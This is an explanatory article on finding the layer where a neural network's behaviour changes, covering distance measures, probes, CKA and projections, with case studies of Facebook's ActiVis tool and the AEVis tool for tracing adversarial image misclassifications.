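# Inspecting a neural network's representations layer by layer to find where its behaviour changes

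## What a layer represents and what it means to locate a change

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word. It does this through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers in it, called weights, until the outputs on known examples are mostly correct. When a trained network mislabels a picture, or answers differently after further training, the output alone does not show which layer the difference arose in. Localisation means finding that layer, or more narrowly the position or unit within it.

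Most of the tools come from two fields, visual analytics and mechanistic interpretability. Visual analytics uses interactive displays to help people explore a model. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field's early years, when most of the work concerned image networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the internal parts of a network that cause a given behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) reviews its methods across images, sound and text.

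### From pixels and words to layers of numbers

The smallest part of a layer is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Cirillo and colleagues use "activation" for the output of any component, including a whole layer. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of all its units' activations for that input, listed in a fixed order. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, a vector of 2,000 numbers marks a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, where distances and angles can be calculated in the same way.

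Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. A filter might be three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel or feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Deeper layers tend to have more channels on coarser grids. For ResNet-50, a widely used photo classifier, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list a stage with 512 channels of 28 by 28 activations, then one with 1,024 channels of 14 by 14, then one with 2,048 channels of 7 by 7. The representation shrinks from 401,408 numbers to 200,704 and then to 100,352, and an entry in one of these vectors has no counterpart in the others.

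A transformer, the design behind current language models, has another layout. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector of fixed length. Every layer then adds to that vector twice. An attention step adds material drawn from other positions, and a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds the result of a calculation on the position itself. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give equations for this that amount to

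h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l),

where h(l) is the vector entering layer l, a(l) the attention output and m(l) the MLP output. The running vector h is the residual stream. Its length stays the same from bottom to top, so subtracting h(l) from h(l+1) gives exactly what layer l contributed.

A channel has a filter behind it, and a person can look at its grid as a picture, but a single coordinate of the residual stream need not correspond to anything. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix that mixes the coordinates. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match and get the same model with entirely different coordinates. In trained models, however, the coordinates are not all alike. In large ones, a few coordinates hold values up to 20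 times larger than any other, which Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute to the optimiser, the routine that updates the weights during training.

### Three comparisons

To locate a change, researchers must first choose what to compare. Three comparisons are common, and each answers a different question.

Comparing two inputs in one model shows where the network begins to process them differently. At each layer, the two inputs' vectors share the same coordinates, so the analyst can subtract one from the other directly. With text, the analyst also has to match up token positions, and often uses the last token of each prompt. The diverging point is the layer at which the two representations begin to differ markedly.

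The clearest case of this comparison is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker replaces an image x with x + δ, keeping every entry of δ below a small limit and choosing δ so that the label changes. Such a δ is easy to find when the network's weights are known, because the calculus used in training to find how to shift each weight to reduce the error also gives the direction in which to shift each pixel to increase it. The two images are nearly the same at the input and may look identical to a person, but they end with different labels, so the gap between them must widen somewhere in the network. Small gaps can grow through many layers, which also makes it hard to guarantee that no attack exists. Cirillo and colleagues describe methods that track a whole region of possible alterations layer by layer and bound where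 it can end up, but the errors in these bounds accumulate and make them inaccurate in deep networks.

Following one input through successive layers shows how the output takes shape and what each layer adds to it. In a transformer, these contributions can be measured. Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on ten school mathematics problems and divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the stream it was added to. The ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. They also applied the logit lens, which puts an intermediate layer through the model's output step to show which tokens that layer favours. These intermediate predictions began to approach the final ones at about the depth where the ratio dropped. Ten problems of one kind are a narrow base,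 though the paper's appendix reports the main results on other models as well.

The remaining comparison runs one input through two models to find which part of the processing differs between them. Usually one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, made by training the base model further on a narrower set of data. Because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, units in the same place can often still be paired. Shone and Dunlap (2026) rely on this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version to find the ones behind a trained-in behaviour. If two networks start from separate random weights, unit 17 in one has nothing to do with unit 17 in the other, so subtracting their vectors gives a meaningless result.

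### Instruments for comparing representations

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. For vectors u and v with n entries it is

d(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²].

Cosine distance ignores length and depends only on the angle between the vectors:

1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) lie 5 apart by the Euclidean measure, yet their cosine distance is 0, because they point the same way.

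The outsized coordinates that Elhage and colleagues studied can distort both measures. Suppose a vector has 1,280 entries, the width of their test model, and 1,279 of them have size 1 while one has size 20. That one entry supplies nearly a quarter of the squared length, and it can dominate a comparison that appears to cover the whole layer.

Euclidean distances from different layers are also hard to compare because they depend on the number of activations and their scale. If two images differ by 0.1 in every activation, their distance is 0.1 × √n, which is about 63 at the ResNet-50 stage with 401,408 activations and about 32 at the stage with 100,352. The distance halves even though each activation still differs by 0.1. Scale can change even when the width stays constant. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if each transformer layer adds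 an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum after L layers is L, so the stream's length grows roughly as √L. Csordás and colleagues observed rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. A distance of 5 corresponds to an angle of 29 degrees between two streams of length 10, but only about half a degree between two streams of length 500.

The angle usually matters more, because most current transformers rescale the stream before each component reads it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that the next block's output therefore depends far more on the stream's direction than on its size. To compare layers, an analyst has to normalise first, for example by using cosine distance or by dividing each distance by the typical distance between inputs at that layer. How much this changes the result depends on the model and the instrument. In designs that normalise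 after each addition, the stream stays bounded, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that counters the growth by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of components that have contributed to it. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compared raw and normalised vectors for recovering the grammatical links in a sentence, and the best scores were nearly the same, at 0.7755 raw and 0.7741 normalised. The choice made a visible difference only at the deepest layers, where the raw lengths rose sharply.

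That test used a trained instrument, a probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations to test what can be read from them. In Alain and Bengio's formulation the probe for layer k computes

softmax(W h + b),

where h is the layer's representation, W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The network itself stays fixed throughout; Alain and Bengio liken probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Their scores can stand side by side where distances cannot, since an error rate means the same thing at every layer.

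On ResNet-50, the probe's error in naming the object in a photograph fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer probed. The layers can't add information about the photograph that wasn't in the pixels, but they put it into a form that a simple classifier can use more easily. Some of the fall might come from the probes themselves, because Alain and Bengio gave each probe one number per channel and deeper layers have more channels. But the error still fell from 77% to 51% across the six layers that all have 1,024 channels. In their small network for handwritten digits, the layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% even before training, when the weights were random. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available at a layer, but not whether training put it there or whether the network uses it.

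For two models with unrelated coordinates, or for two layers of different size, the usual instrument is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts among the most widely used measures of its kind. CKA compares arrangements of inputs and needs no match between units. One feeds the same set of inputs, perhaps several thousand images, to both layers and stacks the resulting vectors as the rows of two tables, X and Y, shifting every column so that its average is zero. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define the linear version as

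CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The formula is equivalent to working out how similar every pair of inputs is in one layer, doing the same in the other layer, and measuring how well the two sets of similarities agree. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the points of a layer leaves the similarities between pairs as they were, and multiplying every activation by the same factor cancels out of the fraction, so neither affects the score.

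Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of the older correlation-based scores. The older scores also did reasonably well on transformers, so CKA's large lead is specific to the test on image networks. The researchers also compared CKA with probes in a network eight times deeper than its original design. CKA rated more than half of the layers as very similar to the last one, and probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway up, so two very different methods identified the same stretch of layers as contributing little. However, CKA compares layers over a whole set of inputs, so it cannot show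 where the network went wrong on a single image.

A projection lets people inspect a layer's representations by eye, on a map, usually in two dimensions, where each point stands for one input's representation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and plots the points along the first two. The method t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points on the map so that the neighbour probabilities there match as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted network and looks for a flat layout that preserves the links. Since t-SNE and UMAP mainly keep neighbours together, the gaps between distant clusters on their maps can mislead, and CKA has distortions of its own. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang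 and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the use of such a map with an example from Rauber and colleagues. After training, the classes of test images separate into distinct groups, and many of the misclassified images lie among neighbours of another class, including a handwritten 3 that closely resembles some of the 5s.

### A worked example with four layers

In a hypothetical example, an attacker has altered a photograph of a panda so that a four-layer image network labels it a monkey. At each layer, an analyst averages the representations of many ordinary panda photographs, does the same for monkeys, and measures the Euclidean distance from the altered image's representation to each average.

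| Layer | Distance from panda average | Distance from monkey average | Nearer class | Move away from panda since the previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | panda | – |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | panda | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | monkey | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.9 | monkey | 1.5 |

In the table, the nearest class changes at layer 3, but the largest single move away from the panda average occurs between layers 3 and 4. Either can correctly be called the place where the change happens, so a report that names a layer is ambiguous unless it also states its criterion.

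The flip is more robust to changes of scale than the largest move. It compares two distances within the same layer, so a change of units affects both alike and cannot alter which is smaller. The largest move compares distances at different layers, so it depends on the scale of each. Suppose that ordinary panda photographs have mean distances of 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0 from the panda average at layers 1 to 4. Dividing by those figures makes the altered image's distances from the panda average 1.0, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.05. The largest move is now between layers 2 and 3, and the distance barely changes after that. The flip is still uncertain, because the margin at layer 3 is only 0.2 and a different sample of pandas and monkeys might reverse the result.

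Neither criterion identifies a cause. The altered image's representation had already shifted slightly at layer 2, so layer 3 may only have magnified that shift.

### From an overview to an intervention

In practice, analysts usually work from coarse to fine. They start with an overview of all layers, such as a curve of distances, a row of probe scores, a grid of CKA values or a series of small maps, which suggests one layer or a short range to examine. There they check which inputs cluster with the wrong class and what those inputs have in common, then look at the single channels or neurons whose activations differ most. Finally, they intervene by changing some of those activations, for instance by copying them in from another run, and check whether the output changes too. Cirillo and colleagues explain this order by saying that observing activations generates hypotheses about which parts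 matter, and interventions test them. Leaving interventions until last also saves compute, because a test that copies activations across needs a separate run of the network for every component, and a single layer of ResNet-50 can hold 400,000 activations.

Researchers have long distrusted the single-unit step in language models because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Results from 2026 have weakened that objection. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features that researchers extract by training a separate network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%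 or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about who wrote a Gospel, and adds the token "John" in both cases.

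## ActiVis: tracing misclassified questions at Facebook

Before 2017, researchers mostly used projections of a network's hidden layers (the layers between input and output) as printed illustrations. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used them to study how a network arrives at its errors. ActiVis, a tool built at Facebook, later linked such projections to the activations of single neurons and made both interactive.

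### Maps of hidden activity

Rauber and colleagues used three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers cropped from colour photographs (SVHN) and photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). They trained two networks on each collection, an MLP with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and a convolutional network. They recorded a layer's activations for 2,000 test images, used t-SNE to lay out the images and coloured each point by its true class.

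The neighbourhood hit measures how well the classes separate on a map. It is the share of each point's six nearest neighbours that belong to the point's own class, averaged over all points. With ten equally common classes, a random layout would score about 10%.

| Images | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit | Network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% | – |
| MNIST | MLP, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% | – |
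| MNIST | MLP, last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% | 98.52% |
| SVHN | MLP, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% | – |
| SVHN | MLP, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% | 77.38% |
| SVHN | MLP, last hidden layer, trained | 67.00% | 77.38% |
| SVHN | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% | 79.19% |

Training improved the separation between classes, and in most of the networks the last hidden layer separated them better than the first. But the MNIST digits were already well separated in the untrained network and in the raw pixels, so clear separation doesn't prove that the network has learned much. On CIFAR-10, only about half of a typical point's neighbours shared its class, yet the network labelled 79% of the images correctly. Rauber and colleagues therefore conclude that clear separation implies an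 easy classification task, but that poor separation doesn't necessarily imply a hard one.

Some misclassified images sat inside another class's cluster, such as a 9 whose dark right-hand border could pass for part of a malformed 2. Many other errors lay in what the researchers call confusion zones, where several classes overlap. In the CIFAR-10 map, most of the errors fell in one such zone near the centre. A map could also reveal mislabelled data. The convolutional network made only two errors on a sample of SVHN training images, and one of those images had the wrong label.

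In the SVHN maps, each digit also unexpectedly formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark. Rauber and colleagues guessed that this difference was making the task needlessly hard, so they removed it by converting every image to a picture of its edges, then retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the MLP and 0.65 for the convolutional network, and the double clusters disappeared. This supports their guess, although other researchers already knew that a related kind of preprocessing sometimes helps on this dataset.

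They also traced how images moved between layers of the MNIST network. They mapped each hidden layer with t-SNE, starting every time from the first layer's layout to keep the maps comparable, and joined each image's four positions into a trail. Few trails crossed from one cluster to another, so most digits were already among their own class at the first hidden layer, and the later layers mainly tightened the clusters. A trail that does cross suggests a layer to inspect, though t-SNE can create or hide outliers depending on its random start.

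### What Facebook's engineers needed

Rauber and colleagues examined small image networks that they had trained themselves. At Facebook, many people trained models on an internal platform called FBLearner Flow, which let them pick an existing design and run it without writing code. The platform reported accuracy and similar statistics, but offered few ways to look inside a deep network. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues built a tool to fill this gap, which they describe in *ACTIVIS* (2017). From April 2016 they held design sessions with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists.

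The models took text, images and tables of numbers, sometimes all at once, and their training data could run to billions of rows. Their designs were too varied and too branched for tools that assumed a simple chain of layers. Some staff routinely checked a model on their own collection of examples whose correct labels they knew, looking at how it handled each one. Others found single examples uninformative, particularly when each contained thousands of numbers, and preferred to compare groups, such as articles on one topic. Kahng and colleagues concluded that ActiVis had to show single examples and groups side by side.

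### The graph, the matrix and the map

ActiVis opens with a graph of the model that runs from input on the left to output on the right. The graph often has more than 100 nodes, with separate ones for operations and for the data that pass between them. Clicking on a data node, such as the output of a layer, shows that layer's activations.

The main display is a matrix with a row for each class and a column for each neuron. Each cell contains a circle, which is darker when the neuron's average activation over the class is higher. The user can add a row for a single example or for a subset of examples that meet a condition, such as containing a certain phrase, having a feature above some value, or having a given true or predicted label. Sorting the columns by one class's averages groups the neurons that respond most to that class, which makes it easier to see whether a particular example follows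 the same pattern.

The calculation behind the matrix is short. Let A be a table with one row per example and one column per neuron, and let S have one row per example and one column per subset, with a 1 wherever the example belongs to the subset. The product

SᵀA

gives each subset's total activation at every neuron, and dividing each row by the number of examples in that subset gives the averages. The work grows in proportion to the number of examples and takes roughly as long as testing the model. Kahng and colleagues ran it on datasets as large as 5 million training examples.

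Averages can hide how a neuron's activation varies within a class. A neuron with activation 1 for half of a class and 0 for the other half has the same average as a neuron at 0.5 throughout. When a researcher in the design sessions asked for more detail, the team first tried adding the variance and distribution of each neuron's activations. Others objected that such summaries still do not show patterns across many neurons, so the team added a t-SNE map of the individual examples. The map is linked to the matrix, so pointing at a row highlights its examples on the map, and clicking on a dot adds that example to the matrix.

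A third panel shows about 1,000 examples as small squares, grouped by true class, with correctly classified examples on the left and errors on the right. Each square's fill colour shows its true class and its border colour shows the predicted class, so a run of errors with the same border stands out.

### Susan's questions

The paper's main example follows an invented user, Susan, who trains a convolutional network to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. The network's filters slide over runs of words instead of patches of pixels. Li and Roth labelled the questions for question-answering research in *Learning Question Classifiers*. The training set has 5,500 questions in six broad classes: abbreviation, entity, description, human, location and numeric value.

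Susan trains the model with the default settings, then opens ActiVis. She knows from other models that performance depends strongly on the last hidden layer, so she clicks on that node. In the matrix, the rows for the six classes look clearly different, which is encouraging. On the map, however, the classes overlap. Both can be true because classes can have distinct averages even when many of their members overlap.

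In the panel of examples, she finds many errors among the numeric questions. She adds four questions to the matrix to compare them: numbers 38 and 47, which the model classified correctly, and numbers 120 and 126, which it got wrong. The activation patterns of the two pairs are very different. This difference alone is weak evidence of where the errors began, because the output layer calculates the label from the last hidden layer. Two questions that get different labels must differ in that layer, even if the difference arose much earlier.

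Susan learns more from the borders of the misclassified questions, many of which have the colour of the description class. When she reads these questions, she notices that they often begin with "What is". Requests for a description typically begin this way, but so do numeric questions such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She defines a subset of all questions starting with those words, and ActiVis adds its average activations as a new row. The activations look scattered, and she takes the lack of a visible pattern as a sign that the model may not have learned to distinguish the different kinds of "What is" question. She decides to train more models with other settings, for example ones that consider longer runs of words.

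The scattered row is weaker evidence than it appears, because "What is" questions belong to several classes and their average would mix several patterns even if the model classified every question correctly. A sharper test would split the subset by true class and compare the numeric questions that the model got right with those it labelled as descriptions. Susan could define such subsets in ActiVis, but she doesn't.

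Her diagnosis is still plausible. In Li and Roth's separate set of 500 test questions, 138 ask for descriptions, including 123 that ask for definitions, so a model could easily learn to associate "What is" with descriptions. Their own classifier, which used quite different methods, misclassified "What is the speed hummingbirds fly?" as a question about an animal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2008) report in *Classifying What-type Questions by Head Noun Tagging* that "what" questions are harder to classify than other types. They propose using the noun that carries the meaning, which is "diameter" in the golf-ball question. Susan's remedy could work similarly, because a filter four words wide covers "What is the diameter" in one step, which a three-word filter can't do.

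Some of the errors may also come from the labels. Li and Roth point out that "What is the PH scale?" could be answered with a number or a definition, but their annotators had to choose one class per question. Changing the settings would not fix such cases. The scenario ends with the decision to retrain and gives no accuracy for the new models.

### Three sessions with Facebook staff

Kahng and colleagues also watched three employees use the tool on their own text models and data. Each 60-minute session included an interview about the person's usual work and an introduction to ActiVis, and the participants thought aloud as they used it. Kahng and colleagues call them Bob, Dave and Carol. Bob, a software engineer experienced in language processing, and Dave, a newer engineer, were both building models to detect what a person intends, for instance that someone who writes "I need a ride" is looking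 for transport. Carol was a data scientist with a doctorate in language processing.

Bob and Dave valued being able to enter their own test cases and compare them with other examples of the same class. Bob began with the graph because he was curious about the convolution steps. He found where the model adds padding, the filler that brings texts to a common length, then opened the convolution's output. Some words produced strong activations, while others he had expected to matter produced weak ones. Carol noticed that some texts with very different content had surprisingly similar activations, and that some neurons never became active. She suspected the training settings were at fault and decided to change them.

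One engineer asked for the tool to suggest subsets to examine, such as phrases whose activation patterns closely match or sharply differ from those of a given example. This would have helped because the number of possible subsets is unlimited, and Susan found hers only by reading the questions and noticing how they began.

The sessions show that people who knew their models could form new hypotheses within an hour, but not that the hypotheses were right or that Bob and Carol would have missed them using ordinary methods. Kahng and colleagues report no comparison group and no results from Carol's changes, and they leave a longer study of the tool's effect on model training to future work. The paper also describes a scientist called Alice who improves a ranking model after seeing many inactive neurons, but this scenario is a composite based on discussions with several teams, so the improvement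 is not a measured result.

### Choosing the layer

After opening a layer in ActiVis, the user can narrow a problem down to particular examples, a subset they share, and the neurons that respond differently. ActiVis gives no comparable help with choosing the layer, because its graph shows how the parts of the model connect but not where the classes start to mix.

The first two versions of ActiVis displayed the activations of all layers at once. This was overwhelming for complex models, which could have close to 100 operations, and engineers said they usually cared about only a few nodes. The team therefore separated the model's graph from the display of activations. To save computing time and storage, ActiVis computes activations in advance only for nodes that the model's developer has listed. Users can request others, but a fault that first appears in an unlisted layer is easy to miss.

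Users can still search for the point of divergence by hand. ActiVis can display several layers together, and Kahng and colleagues show maps of the question model's last two hidden layers and its output, in which the classes become steadily more distinct. Susan could have added her four questions to the matrix at each of these layers and looked for where they diverged. But users must know which layers are worth opening, and Hohman and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the ActiVis paper, class the tool as one for "model users", people with some technical background who are new to neural networks and therefore least likely to have Susan's experience.

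Experts can run into the same difficulty. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a specialist in adversarial attacks who normally starts from a layer he knows to be important. With a new architecture, he said, "I may not know which layer to start with", and he has to go through many of them, which he finds tedious. The paper's tool, AEVis, adds visual cues to the overview of the network to help users choose a layer.

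## AEVis: why an altered panda image was classified as a monkey

Liu and colleagues built AEVis with the team that won both attack contests, in which entrants tried to fool image classifiers, at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. The team's method cut the accuracy of ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, from 96.3% on ordinary images to 0.9% on altered copies. But the team had no efficient way to explain why a particular image fooled the network, and they wanted such explanations to design better attacks and defences.

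Two members of the team, called E1 and E2 in the papers, shaped the tool. E2 asked whether the network's processing of an image and its altered copy diverges at a few critical layers or gradually through the network. E1 also wanted to compare the altered image with normal images of the class the network assigned it to. The main example therefore uses a normal panda, an altered panda that ResNet-101 classified as a guenon monkey, and a normal guenon monkey. The diverging point is where the network starts to process the altered panda differently from the normal panda, and the merging point is where it starts to process the altered panda like the monkey. The two points need separate explanations, because a network that fails to recognise a panda could still choose any of its other classes.

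The first version of AEVis appeared in 2018. An extended version, with Kelei Cao as first author, followed in 2020.

### The smallest set of feature maps

The experts had found it misleading to identify the neurons that matter by taking the most active ones. In one photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, the most active neuron in ResNet-101 responds to balls. A ball in the picture can activate a neuron strongly and still have little to do with the label "sheepdog".

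AEVis looks instead for a datapath, the smallest set of feature maps that preserves the network's prediction, along with the connections between them. It selects whole feature maps because a network has millions of neurons, and all the neurons in one map look for the same pattern at different positions. In the 2020 version, Liu and colleagues define the best set as the one that minimises

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|,

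where p(x) is the normal prediction for image x, p(x; S) is the prediction when only the maps in S take part, and |S| is the number of maps in S. The constant λ sets the price of keeping a map. Suppose that p is the probability of "panda", currently 0.90, and that λ is 0.001. If dropping a map lowers the probability to 0.89, the squared change is only 0.0001, so the map isn't worth its price. If dropping it lowers the probability to 0.80, the squared change is 0.01, so the map stays.

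Nobody can test every set, since even 1,000 maps have more than 10³⁰⁰ subsets. AEVis therefore replaces the choice between keeping and dropping a map with a gate, a number z between 0 and 1 that multiplies the map's activations. It then adjusts all the gates by gradient descent, the kind of routine that trains networks, to minimise

(p(x) − p(x; z))² + λ|z|.

AEVis uses the gates from distillation guided routing (DGR), a method by Wang and colleagues. According to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020), DGR attaches a gate to every channel and adjusts the gates so that the network still makes the same prediction. A penalty pushes the gates of dispensable channels towards 0. This produces a list of gate values for each layer, and AEVis compares two images by the distance between their lists.

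On the sheepdog photograph, the 2018 version left the ball detector out of its five most critical maps. Four of the five respond to features such as a dog's ears and head. The fifth responds to white stripes with black edges, which puzzled Liu and colleagues until they looked at more sheepdogs and noticed that many have a white strip between their dark eyes.

### Two datapaths for one deer

A network may have several maps that do nearly the same job, and the smallest set needs only one of them. Liu and colleagues showed this with a six-layer network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For one picture of a deer, they extracted two datapaths that scored almost equally well, with objective values less than 0.127 apart. Each datapath contained a different map that detects a deer's head.

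When the analyst compares two images, the search may pick one deer-head map for the normal image and the other for the altered image. The datapaths then appear to diverge even though the network detected the head in both. Merging shows up as maps that two datapaths share, so these chance differences also hide it, and the 2018 version often missed it as a result.

The 2020 version adds a term that rewards shared maps. For image i, it minimises

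(p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ; zᵢ))² + λ|zᵢ| + γ Σ ‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖,

where the sum covers the images whose datapaths AEVis has already extracted, and γ sets the strength of the preference. When two maps are interchangeable, the search now picks the one that an earlier datapath already uses. Liu and colleagues first tried to find all the datapaths at once, but had trouble keeping every image's predicted label intact, so AEVis extracts them one after another, starting for example with the altered image. The result may therefore depend on the order. A high γ could also conceal a real difference, if the network does use separate but equivalent maps for the two images.

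Later work has found the same ambiguity elsewhere. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different subnetworks can reproduce a small model's behaviour without error. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar redundancy in three language models. One test question was a riddle about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar". Overwriting 12 neurons with their activations from a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba", made the models prefer "Simba". For each such question, Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where overwriting all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

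The selected maps can also change with the example images. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running the search on many random subsamples of the images and keeping only the parts of the network that nearly always reappear. Their formula gives the number of images that can be added, removed or replaced without changing those parts. If each subsample leaves out 90% of the images on average and a part must appear in more than 95% of the runs, the guarantee covers any five changes. In tests on ResNet-101 and other models, the subnetworks found this way were also smaller and more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image. AEVis has no comparable check. Its constraint makes the datapaths of different images more alike, but a second panda photograph might still give a different datapath.

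Another problem is that the objective rewards any set of units that reproduces the prediction, including units that the network did not use. Switching off an active neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, which can activate a neuron that was inactive in the original run. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) tested the possible extent of this problem on 1,000 photographs with VGG-16, an older image network. It used a search designed to find such solutions while pursuing the same objective, and about 69% of the neurons selected had originally been inactive. For DGR, the figure was about 8% when every gate started at 1, and higher when the gates started at random values.

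AEVis trains its gates the same way as DGR, so some maps in its datapaths may have played no part in the original prediction. The share is probably lower than for single neurons, because a map is silent only if every neuron in it is. The 2018 version was less prone to this problem because it gave silent maps an importance of zero. It estimated importance by multiplying a map's activations by their gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the activations.

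### Three curves across the network

AEVis draws the datapaths as three curves over a diagram of the network, with the altered panda's curve between those of the normal panda and the monkey. At each layer, the gap between the outer curves is proportional to the distance between the normal panda's datapath and the monkey's. The middle curve divides this gap in the same ratio as the altered panda's distances from those two datapaths. For example, if the altered panda's datapath is 1 unit from the normal panda's and 3 from the monkey's, its curve is a quarter of the way from the normal panda's curve to the monkey's.

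This layout makes a gradual shift from panda to monkey easy to see, but it can hide other changes. If the altered image's datapath moved equally far from both of the others, the ratio would stay the same, so the middle curve would not move.

When the analyst opens a layer, AEVis shows its critical feature maps as cells in a treemap, a rectangle divided into smaller ones. The treemap groups the maps by the datapaths they belong to, so the analyst can look for unshared maps at a diverging point and shared maps at a merging point. How full each cell is can show how much more active the map is for one image than for another, or how much it contributes to a later result. When the analyst chooses a map, AEVis displays the patterns that map responds to and a heat map of its activations on each image.

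### The ear that the network missed

E1 chose two images that a scoring method rated as only moderately suspicious, because he thought subtle changes with large effects would be the most informative. One was a panda's head that ResNet-101 labelled a guenon monkey, and the other was a cannon that it labelled a racket. For the panda, he also supplied ten normal monkey photographs. AEVis used the one whose datapath was most similar to the altered panda's, which makes merging easier to find than it would be with a typical monkey.

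The overview uses letters to label a few layers of interest among the 101. The altered panda's curve begins to leave the normal panda's at layer A and merges with the monkey's at layer E. E1 first opened layer C, where the gap between the two pandas' curves had become noticeably large, and selected the map whose activation differed most between the two images. This map responds to black circular patches that resemble a panda's ear or eye. The neurons covering the ear were active on the normal image but not on the altered one.

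To find out why, E1 used contribution analysis, the main addition to the 2020 version. It works like the search for a datapath, except that it tries to preserve the activation of a chosen map instead of the final prediction. It looks for the smallest set of earlier maps that keeps

(f(x) − f(x; z))² + λ|z|

low, where f(x) is the activation to be explained, again with a term that favours shared maps. At first, Liu and colleagues applied this to the whole of the chosen map, but other strongly active areas distorted the results. In one example, the relevant earlier map came only third, behind two irrelevant ones. When they limited the calculation to neurons that the analyst had marked, the relevant map moved to first place. Each calculation takes about five seconds, whereas extracting the datapaths takes a few minutes in advance.

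E1 marked the neurons over the ear and traced their activation back to layer A. The largest contribution came from a map that detects boundaries between black and white. It responded to the outline of the ear in the normal panda but not in the altered one. E1 then repeated the trace from several maps in layers D and E that also differed strongly between the two images, and reached the same boundary detector each time. He concluded that the detector's failure was the root cause of the misclassification.

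The traces support part of this conclusion by showing that the ear detector depends on the boundary detector, which responds differently to the altered image. It remains unknown whether copying the boundary detector's activations from the normal panda's run into the altered image's run would restore the ear detector's response and the panda label. The agreement between the traces adds only limited evidence because they all follow one image through one network.

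### The face in the corner

To investigate the merging, E1 started at the output end and looked for the map in layer E that contributed most to the label "monkey". That map detects monkeys in various settings. On the monkey photograph, it was active over the face, as expected, but on the altered panda it was active at the top of the picture, where he could see no monkey.

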